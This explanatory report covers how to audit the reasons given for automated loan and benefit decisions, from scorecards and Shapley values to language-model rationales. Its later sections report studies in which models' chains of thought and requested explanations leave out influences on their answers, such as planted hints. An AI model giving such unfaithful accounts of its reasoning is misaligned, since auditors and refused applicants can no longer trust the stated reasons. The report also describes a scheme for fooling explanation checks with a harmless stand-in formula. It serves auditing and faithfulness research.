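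Language models don't reliably add useful warnings by themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, but its average of 1.05% for 2025 does not fit its own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranged from 26% to 68.8%.

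Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to the risk in an answer. The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a missing warning as evidence that the decision had no limitations.

### How a stale input leads to accumulated losses

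The most dangerous case limits are those that nobody detects. Solozobov describes a "cascade of uncertainty" with five stages, which a payments company might go through as follows:

1. A table of customers' recent transactions fails to update. The old values are in the right format, so they pass the automatic checks.
2. As in the earlier example, a payment scores 0.62 for fraud risk instead of 0.85 and goes through without review. Nobody notices the error.
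3. The company stores a record that looks just like the record of a harmless payment with a correct score of 0.62.
4. More fraudulent payments go through, but the usual monitoring figures, such as the distribution of scores and the rate of human overrides, stay stable.
5. Losses accumulate until a complaint, an audit or a pattern in another system exposes the problem.

The record is faithful to what the system saw, not to what it should have seen, so its limitations field would be empty.

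Solozobov argues that missed frauds are especially hard to find because a payment that goes through creates no case file. Wrongly blocking a payment usually leads to a review or an appeal. But that depends on people being able to appeal, and someone who loses welfare payments through an automated decision may have no practical way to do so. The lender has a similar problem with refusals based on old debts if applicants do not complain.

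Stage four is the least certain. Solozobov accepts that ordinary monitoring catches many stale tables, because their values stop varying or contain too many zeros. Errors that leave the overall statistics unchanged are harder to catch. Suppose a software update attached each applicant's debts to a different applicant. The average and spread of debts would stay the same, so a monitor that checked only debts would miss the error. One that compared debts with incomes might catch it. The scores of 0.85 and 0.62 are illustrative, and Solozobov has not measured how often real systems go through all five stages.

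### Gaps the system cannot detect

A system cannot list a gap it cannot detect. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem with logs, where no field can show an event that nobody recorded. An empty limitations field could therefore mean the lender checked the case and found nothing, or that it never checked. To distinguish the two, the field should list the checks the lender ran and those it did not, for example: "No gaps found in required documents or file age. Debts not compared with creditors' records."

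Source reconciliation can reveal some of the gaps that the system misses. An auditor compares the inputs stored with a decision against the source system's data for the same date. For the fraudulent payment, this would reveal the transactions missing from the stale table. The auditor could then rerun the model on the correct data and get 0.85. According to Solozobov, most companies do not maintain the links between systems that this requires, so a lender would need to set them up before an audit.

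Spot checks are easier to start. Grattan and colleagues drew 15 notes at random from each month of 2022, about 3% of those written by the unit's junior doctors, and one reviewer compared them with the primary records. A lender could do the same with credit files, including those of applicants it approved. If one file in 20 lists a debt the applicant has already repaid, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such file. If only one file in 100 does, the chance falls to about 45%, so a sample with no errors is weak evidence that rare errors are absent.

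Both checks depend on the source being right. If the car lender never told the credit bureau that the applicant had repaid the loan, the bureau's file and the lender's copy of it will match, and both will be wrong. The auditor would need evidence from outside the bureau, such as the applicant's bank statement or a letter from the car lender.

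## Reasons given for scored and rule-based decisions

A US lender that refuses a loan must explain why, even if every entry in the credit file is correct. This has been required since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The lender gives its reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice, one of the oldest decision summaries that any law requires.

### What a US refusal notice must contain

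A US lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which implements the Act, and in the official commentary on it, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending.)

According to the commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". It need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no limit on the number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely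 to help.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the model's score led to the refusal, the lender must name factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must be ones the officer considered, even if the model scored them too. If the score fell between pass and fail and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The decision record must therefore show which part of the process led to the refusal.

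The reason in the loan summary, a high debt-to-income ratio, is specific enough for a notice. An auditor can't tell from the summary whether that reason is accurate, and it would be incomplete if the applicant's short credit history was also a principal reason.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 the sample forms in Regulation B. The CFPB said in a press release on the 2023 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes them hard to identify, and that the reasons on the sample checklists are not exhaustive. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

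The duty did not change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the withdrawal did not affect the Act or the commentary, and that the CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the notice requirements in place. Those amendments removed liability for neutral lending criteria that merely have a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A lender still breaks the rules by deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a characteristic such as race. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes in October, but the amended rules remain in effect for now.

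Colorado's new rules on automated decisions let lenders use the federal notice to meet the state's disclosure duty if the notice also satisfies the state's requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### Scorecards and reason codes

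Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each characteristic and add them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that a conventional scorecard starts from the "weight of evidence" of each category. To calculate it, the lender divides the category's share among past defaulters by its share among people who repaid, then takes the logarithm. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of the others had a debt ratio above one half, the weight of evidence for that category is log(3), or about 1.1. A statistical model then multiplies each weight by a coefficient to get the points.

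A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "ratio of debt to income", that the lender attaches to each characteristic. To choose which codes to send, the software compares the applicant's points with those of other people. The commentary accepts two comparison groups: applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants. Suppose the lender used a scorecard with three characteristics and a pass mark of 95:

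| Characteristic | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 22 | 40 |
| Payment record | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 99 | 128 |

The applicant lost the most points on the debt ratio (15 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on credit history (25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both methods are lawful, so if the notice gave only one reason, the lender's choice of method would determine which one the applicant saw.

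### Shapley values

On a scorecard, a given debt ratio gets the same points whatever else is in the file. Many newer models combine hundreds of small decision trees, so a high debt ratio can matter more for someone with a short credit history. The debt ratio then has no fixed number of points, and the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two factors.

The usual rule is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted it to loan refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo. Their method starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. Each factor's contribution is the change in the score when it switches, averaged over every possible order. For K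 factors, the contribution of factor k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors other than k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The value v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k.

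With two factors there are only two orders. Suppose the model gives the reference applicant a default risk of 0.10. Switching only the debt ratio raises it to 0.20, switching only the credit history raises it to 0.14, and switching both raises it to 0.31. The debt ratio adds 0.10 if it switches first and 0.17 if it switches second, so its contribution is 0.135. The credit history adds 0.04 or 0.11, so its contribution is 0.075. Together they account for the whole difference of 0.21. (Lenders usually do this calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, because most models add up effects on that scale.)

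The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. But as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, this doesn't show that the lender chose a suitable reference. The contributions also don't always identify the factor to name. A card's balance, limit and share of the limit in use depend on one another, so software has to switch them together and produces one contribution for all three. The applicant can't tell from this whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

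### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of the reference on simulated credit files, using 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 applicants who had barely passed, one drawn at random and the other made up of those most similar to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's trees. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors mattered much less than the choice of reference, since replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

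They also describe one applicant in detail, whom they picked because the change was unusually large. This person had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. The contributions, in log-odds, were:

| Factor | Random reference applicants | Similar reference applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
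| Total, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the random group used as much of their credit as the applicant did, but only 54% of them had an overdue account, so the overdue account was the main difference. Everyone in the similar group had an overdue account, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading reason. Both lists are correct because each compares the applicant with a different group.

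The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet file age counted against them. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that a young file lowered the risk of people who used much of their credit. If a real model behaved this way, the lender would have to disclose file age whenever it was a principal reason. But the notice could list it only as "length of credit history", and almost any reader would assume that the history was too short.

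A factor can also correctly explain a score without revealing much about the applicant's chance of default. In the simulation, the average gap between refused and reference applicants was 1.48, of which use of credit accounted for 0.42. Once the rest of the file was known, learning about use of credit raised the log-odds of default by only 0.19 on average. Overdue accounts and recent credit inquiries can already provide some of the same information.

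### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

An auditor who wants to know how faithful a list of reasons is will find several measures, and they can give opposite answers. Shanklin and colleagues compare three:

- **Infidelity** applies to explanations that give each factor a number. It changes the inputs, uses the numbers to predict how the score will change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
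- **Sufficiency** keeps only the factors that the explanation names and replaces the rest with reference values. It is the amount by which support for the decision drops, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** replaces the named factors and keeps the rest. It is also the drop in support for the decision, but here higher is better, because removing the real reasons should weaken the case for the decision.

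They construct a model with four yes-or-no factors in which the three measures each prefer a different explanation. Its score for the case is 20, and removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation gives four numbers, and its two highest count as the named factors:

| Numbers given to the four factors | Factors named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
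|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The best result in each column is in bold. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a factor never lowers its score. This one constructed example proves that a lender could pass one test and fail another with the same explanation, but it can't show how often real explanations produce such conflicts.

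Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures conflict because they test different claims, not because of measurement errors. One claim is that the high debt ratio was enough for a refusal. Another is that the lender would have approved the loan without it. An explanation that only names the debt ratio doesn't show which claim is meant.

A variant of the earlier loan example shows how much the two claims can differ. A high debt ratio or a short credit history alone raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.31, and the two together also give 0.31. The cut-off is still 0.25, so either factor is enough for a refusal.

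| Reasons named | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 |
| Debt ratio and credit history | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0 | 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21 |

An explanation that names only the debt ratio gets a perfect result for sufficiency but zero for comprehensiveness, because the lender would still refuse the loan for the short history if the applicant paid off the debts. Infidelity is an even worse measure here if the test changes only one factor at a time. Neither change moves the score, so the explanation with the best possible infidelity result gives both factors a contribution of zero and contains no reason for the refusal. Shapley values handle this case better because they give each factor 0.105, so a notice with two reasons would name both.

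### What credit law settles and what it leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application, to ask whether a notice's purpose can determine which measure to use, and find that it gives good grounds for choosing one kind of reference. In a notice, the lender explains why it refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the applicant should be compared with the standard for approval. The notice should also help people see where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the cut-off over someone who passed easily. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

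The commentary only partly supports this conclusion, because it also accepts a comparison with all applicants. There are also many possible references close to the cut-off. Both reference groups in the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov had barely passed, but for almost a third of applicants the leading reason still depended on which group was used.

The law does not settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Overdue accounts add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names the overdue accounts and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the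 lender had the wrong figure for the use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what would happen if only that factor changed would solve this problem, but it would give no weight to either of two factors that are each enough for a refusal. In the modified loan example, changing one such factor has no effect because the other still leads to a refusal. A longer notice would help in both examples. The loan refusal can be explained with two reasons and the other case with four, which is within the number the commentary describes as helpful.

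### True reasons that give useless advice

The situation in the modified loan example is common in systems that apply fixed rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home of its own. Either one alone disqualifies the family. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

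Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it names could reverse the decision. If several independent reasons apply, naming one is enough only when it shares a fact with every other reason. In the loan example, the debt ratio and the credit history share no facts, so a notice has to name both.

To see how often this matters, Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as code, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to software systems. In six of the seven, in at least 95% of the refusals where two or more reasons applied, no single reason would have been enough. These figures give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't show how many real applicants are in this position. They also don't apply directly to credit scores, where several small improvements can add up to an approval. They are more relevant to the automatic rules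 that lenders use alongside a score, such as refusing anyone who has declared bankruptcy.

Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain refusals. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, a person who changed everything the explanation named would still have been refused. Checking whether the reasons were true did almost nothing to identify these explanations, with an AUROC of 0.49 (no better than chance) on refusals with several reasons.

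Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when asked whether the reasons were correct. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the useful ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, had an AUROC of 0.97. An auditor who reviews refusal notices should therefore ask both questions.

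Asking the models to name every rule that applied helped a good deal, especially with the weaker models. But advice can't help applicants who were refused because of facts they can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. Such facts were behind 45% of refusals with several reasons under the food assistance rules and 86% under the housing rules. An honest explanation would make clear to these applicants that applying again is pointless.

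Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate and complete, but it does not require the lender to give advice that works. The CFPB described notices as a way for people to improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes, but it did so in a 2023 circular that is not binding and has since been withdrawn. The ban on leaving out a principal reason gives applicants some protection. In the modified loan example, the credit history was enough for a refusal by itself, so it would be hard to argue that it was not a principal reason.

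### Choosing an explanation that looks innocent

A lender with something to hide can also exploit the freedom to choose among explanations. Shanklin and colleagues, citing *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2022), say that the ambiguity of after-the-fact explanations lets companies select ones that are hard to contest.

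The arithmetic of Shapley values makes one such trick easy. If the refused applicant and the reference applicant have the same value for a factor, that factor's contribution is exactly zero. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.10, adds 0.12 for living in certain postcodes, and adds 0.09 for a high debt ratio. An applicant with both gets 0.31 and a refusal. The lender can choose between two reference applicants, both of whom it would approve:

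| Reference applicant | Reference risk | Contribution of postcode | Contribution of debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different postcode, low debts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Same postcode, low debts | 0.22 | 0 | 0.09 |

With the second reference, the postcode disappears from the list. The contributions still add up to the difference between the scores, and the reference is closer to the cut-off of 0.25, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. If the lender had deliberately chosen the postcodes as a proxy for race, the notice would omit that evidence and break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. An auditor who saw only the notice and the Shapley calculation could not tell that this had happened.

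A lender could also run several methods for each refusal and send whichever list of reasons looked best. In the simulation, using two reasonable reference groups produced different leading reasons for 32% of applicants, which suggests that the lender would often have different lists to choose from.

A more elaborate trick would be to tamper with the model's scores during the explanation. With six groups of factors, the Shapley calculation scores 64 combinations of the two applicants' data, many of which may not resemble any real person. Software that detected these combinations could score them with a harmless formula and use the discriminatory one for real applications. To rule this out, an auditor would have to confirm that the explanation system calls the same model as the decision system.

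### Making the reasons checkable

One reply is to use a model that people can read. In a small decision tree, the reason for a refusal is the set of conditions that led to it, so the lender doesn't need a separate tool to estimate the reason. An additive model, such as a scorecard, gives each factor an effect that doesn't depend on the others. The postcode model above is additive, and an auditor who could read it would see the 0.12 whichever reference the lender had chosen.

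A decision tree can grow too large for anyone to follow, as State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) acknowledge in *REASONX*, a tool for querying such trees. Some companies keep a complex model and train a simple tree to imitate it, but the tree's reasons are then only as good as its match to the original. Even in a small tree, the path to a refusal doesn't show whether a different path would have ended in approval. For example, if an applicant is refused at the tree's first check, on debt ratio, the lender has to follow the other branch to find out that the applicant's short credit history would also have led to a refusal.

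A lender that keeps a complex model can declare in advance how it will derive the reasons it gives. The declaration would fix the model version, the grouping of factors, the reference applicants, the treatment of factors that work together, and the number of reasons in a notice. This would stop the lender from picking a convenient method for each applicant and let an auditor recalculate the reasons for a sample of refusals. The lender must also keep the reference applicants' data for the recalculation, because a group drawn a year later would contain different people.

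A lender could declare its method from the start and still choose a bad one, such as using only references from the same postcode. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want the choices reported with a justification. An auditor could also recalculate the sample with another defensible reference group and report how often the leading reason changes.

The strongest check is access to the model itself. In the modified loan example, an auditor would need to rerun the model with a lower debt ratio, with a longer credit history, and with both. The first two reruns would each return 0.31 and the third 0.10, which would show that the notice had to name both factors. Vendors may object that the model is a trade secret, as companies do when people use their GDPR right to an explanation. A vendor could partly resolve this concern by letting the auditor submit test applications without seeing the model's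 internals, but the auditor would still need evidence that the tested model was the one that had refused the loan.

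## Reasons given by language models

An auditor who has a lender's scoring model and reference applicants can recalculate the reasons for a refusal. But a language model writes its reasons as ordinary text, and no formula links that text to the decision. In an earlier example, the lender used a language model to read an applicant's letter about a missed payment, and the output was "not a sufficient reason". Suppose the rationale field adds that the letter gives no dates for the hospital stay that the applicant says caused the missed payment. An auditor can check the letter for dates. Finding out whether the missing dates led to the output takes more work, because the model could have written the same sentence even if something else led to it.

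### Three texts that can fill the rationale field

The sentence about the dates could come from any of three texts:

| Text | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model that makes the decision | Before its answer |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's summarising software | Once there is a chain of thought to summarise |
| Requested explanation | The model that made the decision, or another one | After the decision |

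Of the chain of thought, the summary and the requested explanation, only the chain of thought can have influenced the decision, because a model draws on its own earlier text when it writes an answer. The summary is for the customer, and according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the deciding model never receives it. A requested explanation is written after the decision. Both can still be accurate, but the auditor has to treat them as reports from a system that may lack information about how the decision was made.

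A summary can also introduce errors. If the chain of thought mentioned a loan officer's comment and the summary left it out, the auditor would see an incomplete reason and might blame the wrong model.

If the lender's template asks for the reason before the decision, the model can use the reason when it decides, much as it would use a short chain of thought. If the decision comes first, the model writes the reason to fit a decision it has already written. An auditor cannot tell which came first from a summary that contains only the finished sentence.

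### What a lender can obtain from providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw chain of thought of the models they host. Newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty reasoning field by default, and customers who change the setting get only a summary written by a different model. OpenAI provides summaries for GPT-6.2 Astra only on request, and Google has a similar arrangement for its Gemini 3 models. All three companies also return the reasoning in a form that customers can't read but can send back so that the model can continue a task.

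A lender can't easily get around this by asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2 and several other models may refuse such requests. A lender can instead ask for a short justification of a decision, but that produces a requested explanation rather than the model's internal reasoning.

The lender therefore has to turn on summaries before it makes the first decision, and even then some will be missing. Claude skips the reasoning on some simple requests. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a reply confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on several GPT-5 models. An auditor who finds an empty field can't tell whether the setting was off, the service had a fault or the model did no reasoning. The count of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google report with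 each response, helps with this. A count of 2,000 next to an empty summary means the model wrote a chain of thought but the lender has no readable trace of it.

Some customers may be able to negotiate access to the full output. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers the older Claude 4 models, told customers who wanted it to contact their account team. A lender using a newer model would have to ask whether that still applies.

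Other models return their full chain of thought. DeepSeek's V4 Pro returns it in a separate field, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have public weights, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how anyone who hosts them can pass on the raw chain of thought. A lender that expects a court to examine its reasons has some cause to prefer such a model.

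A model's full chain of thought is not easy to audit. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a chain of thought with errors in it. Many found it too long and repetitive to follow, and several could not trace the conclusions back to their premises because the model kept correcting itself.

### The planted-hint test

The best-known test of a chain of thought puts a known influence in the prompt and checks whether the text mentions it. It has four steps:

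1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint added, such as "the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch. Repeating both versions several times shows how often the model would have switched anyway.
4. Read the chain of thought for those questions and count how often it mentions the hint.

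If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and its explanation mentions the hint on 50 of them, its disclosure rate is 25%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In most of the other cases, the explanation gave other grounds for the hinted answer. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates don't estimate how a current model would do.

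Even before reasoning models, language models gave explanations that omitted influences on their answers. In a study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the order.

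Real prompts contain hints that nobody planted as a test. The lender's software might include the officer's comment "probably a refusal" in the prompt along with the applicant's letter. If the comment changes the decision but the rationale mentions only the missing dates, the summary doesn't show that the model was partly repeating the officer's opinion. Anyone who treats the model's and the officer's judgements as independent will then be wrong.

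Barez and colleagues note Zaman and Srivastava's objection that hint tests can overstate the problem. This seems partly right, because a short text always leaves something out and a reason can be true without being the only one. But an omission is still serious in an audit when the missing factor would have changed the decision, and hint tests select exactly those cases.

With a hosted model, an outside tester can apply step 4 only to the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summarising software may have left it out. Which of them did so hardly matters for an audit of the rationale field, because the lender has only the summary to put there.

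### Unfaithful reasons without a planted hint

Unfaithful reasoning turns up on ordinary prompts as well as in hint tests, where the strangeness of the hints might seem to explain it. Barez and colleagues describe models that make an arithmetic mistake in one step, such as writing a triangle side as 16 instead of 13, and then use 13 later without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's, so part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

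Explanations that a model gives on request have the same weakness. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When they asked how it got the answer, its response described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built software that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to large numbers of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and investigates the causes. When they ran it on reasoning models, they found many cases in which the cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought. Some of these were cases of unfaithful reasoning that nobody had deliberately induced.

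In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) tested whether unfaithful reasoning goes with wrong answers, using mathematics problems and questions that need several facts. They worked out which earlier steps each step needs for support, compared this with what the model's predictions actually depended on, and counted any dependence beyond the stated support as unfaithful. Answers with more unfaithful dependence consistently came with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but the link with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent. A lender whose reviewers uphold 95% of its refusals therefore knows little about whether the recorded reasons are the real ones. If it has a usable confidence figure, the low-confidence cases are a sensible place to start checking.

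Many researchers have nonetheless treated the chain of thought as an account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on it this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Why hard tasks may be different

The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning concerns tasks that the model can't do without it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) makes the argument roughly as follows. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation to produce each token. Some problems need a series of steps in which each depends on the result of the last, and the number of steps isn't known in advance. For example, to trace a payment through a chain of bank accounts, you have to find each account before you can look up the next. A fixed amount of calculation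 isn't enough for chains of every length. But if the model writes down each account as it finds it, it can read that result and continue for as long as necessary.

In an idealised setting, a language model that may write t(n) steps for an input of length n can provably carry out any calculation that a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) can complete in t(n) steps. For such problems, the model has to do some of the computation in the text it writes.

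Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how far answers depend on the written steps. They took questions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the corrupted step had not determined the result. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose with difficulty:

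| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the planted errors in the mathematics questions were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other questions were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also planted false statements in the school mathematics, where 6.5% of continuations went wrong, and numerical errors in the arithmetic problems among the hard puzzles, where 64.5% did. Difficulty mattered more than the type of error. Some of the wrong answers may have other causes, since the model often gets hard puzzles wrong even without a planted error. The three models in the study are also small and now old, and one with special training in reasoning recovered better from the errors.

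In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. Responses to the hardest mathematics problems almost always contained at least one step that noticeably changed the likely answer, while fewer responses to easy problems did. They also cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task.

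How far a lender can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on the task. The model may need written steps to work out an applicant's income from a year of irregular bank statements, and an error in those steps would probably affect the result. Deciding whether a letter explains a missed payment seems easier, as do many routine decisions, and the model may reach its answer before it writes anything.

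The argument implies that some necessary steps are in the text, but other influences can still be missing. A model could calculate an applicant's income correctly in writing and still give them less credit because of their name. Nwadike and colleagues themselves want researchers to test whether reasoning is faithful instead of assuming it is. If the provider withholds the chain of thought, the lender doesn't have the text that the argument applies to.

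### Finding the step that mattered

Even with the full text in hand, an auditor may not be able to tell which part of it mattered. Du and colleagues measured this directly. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share:

importance of a step = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without it)

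In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important on the page. The first, that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, had no effect on the probability of its final answer. After the second, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to read the reasoning and pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise would allow. Training a model for this task helped a lot on responses with wrong answers, but on responses with correct ones, the trained model still missed most of what a perfect judge could have found.

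They also found that the outcome was often likely from the start. In 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step onward. The later text in those responses mostly confirmed an answer that was already probable.

These were small Qwen3 models working on mathematics, so the figures won't carry over to letters about missed payments. But an auditor who picks one sentence in a chain of thought as decisive is making much the same guess as the judges. Resampling would replace that guess with a measurement, but the model has to continue a half-finished chain of thought. Current Claude models reject requests that supply the start of their answer, and the customer doesn't have the chain of thought anyway. In practice, only the provider or someone running an open model could use this method.

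### Supplying the fact that was missing

An auditor can test some reasons without seeing the model's reasoning. If the stated reason for rejecting a letter is that it gave no dates, the auditor can add dates to a copy and run the model on that. The dates can be made up, because the stated reason is only that the letter lacks them. An employer could test the rejection of a job applicant in the same way, by adding management experience to a copy of a CV that supposedly showed none.

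In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on a large scale. The candidates were possible answers to trivia questions, each with a short profile of a film or person. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one film, and its stated reason for rejecting another was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film and gave the new sentence as its reason. When Rastogi instead added a sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its first choice.

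The football sentence is the control, because any addition to a profile might affect the model's choice. The named fact counts only if it changes the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length does. Rastogi also added both sentences to an option that the model had never mentioned, to test whether it mattered which option received them.

The clearest evidence that the sentence's content mattered came from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters choosing among four options. In 25 cases, only the named fact moved the choice to the rejected option, and in 7, only the irrelevant sentence did. This gives an odds ratio of 3.57 (interval 1.54 to 8.26). In the other 355 cases, either both sentences moved the choice there or neither did. The stated reason therefore had some effect, but the evidence for it comes from only 32 of 387 cases.

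Most of the other comparisons failed. The table gives p-values after a correction for the twelve comparisons in the study, and values below 0.05 count as significant:

| Comparison | Four options, first three models | Four options, three other models | Six options, first three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected option | **0.021** | 1.000 | 0.149 |
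| The same, added to an option the model had not mentioned | 0.243 | 0.245 | **0.017** |

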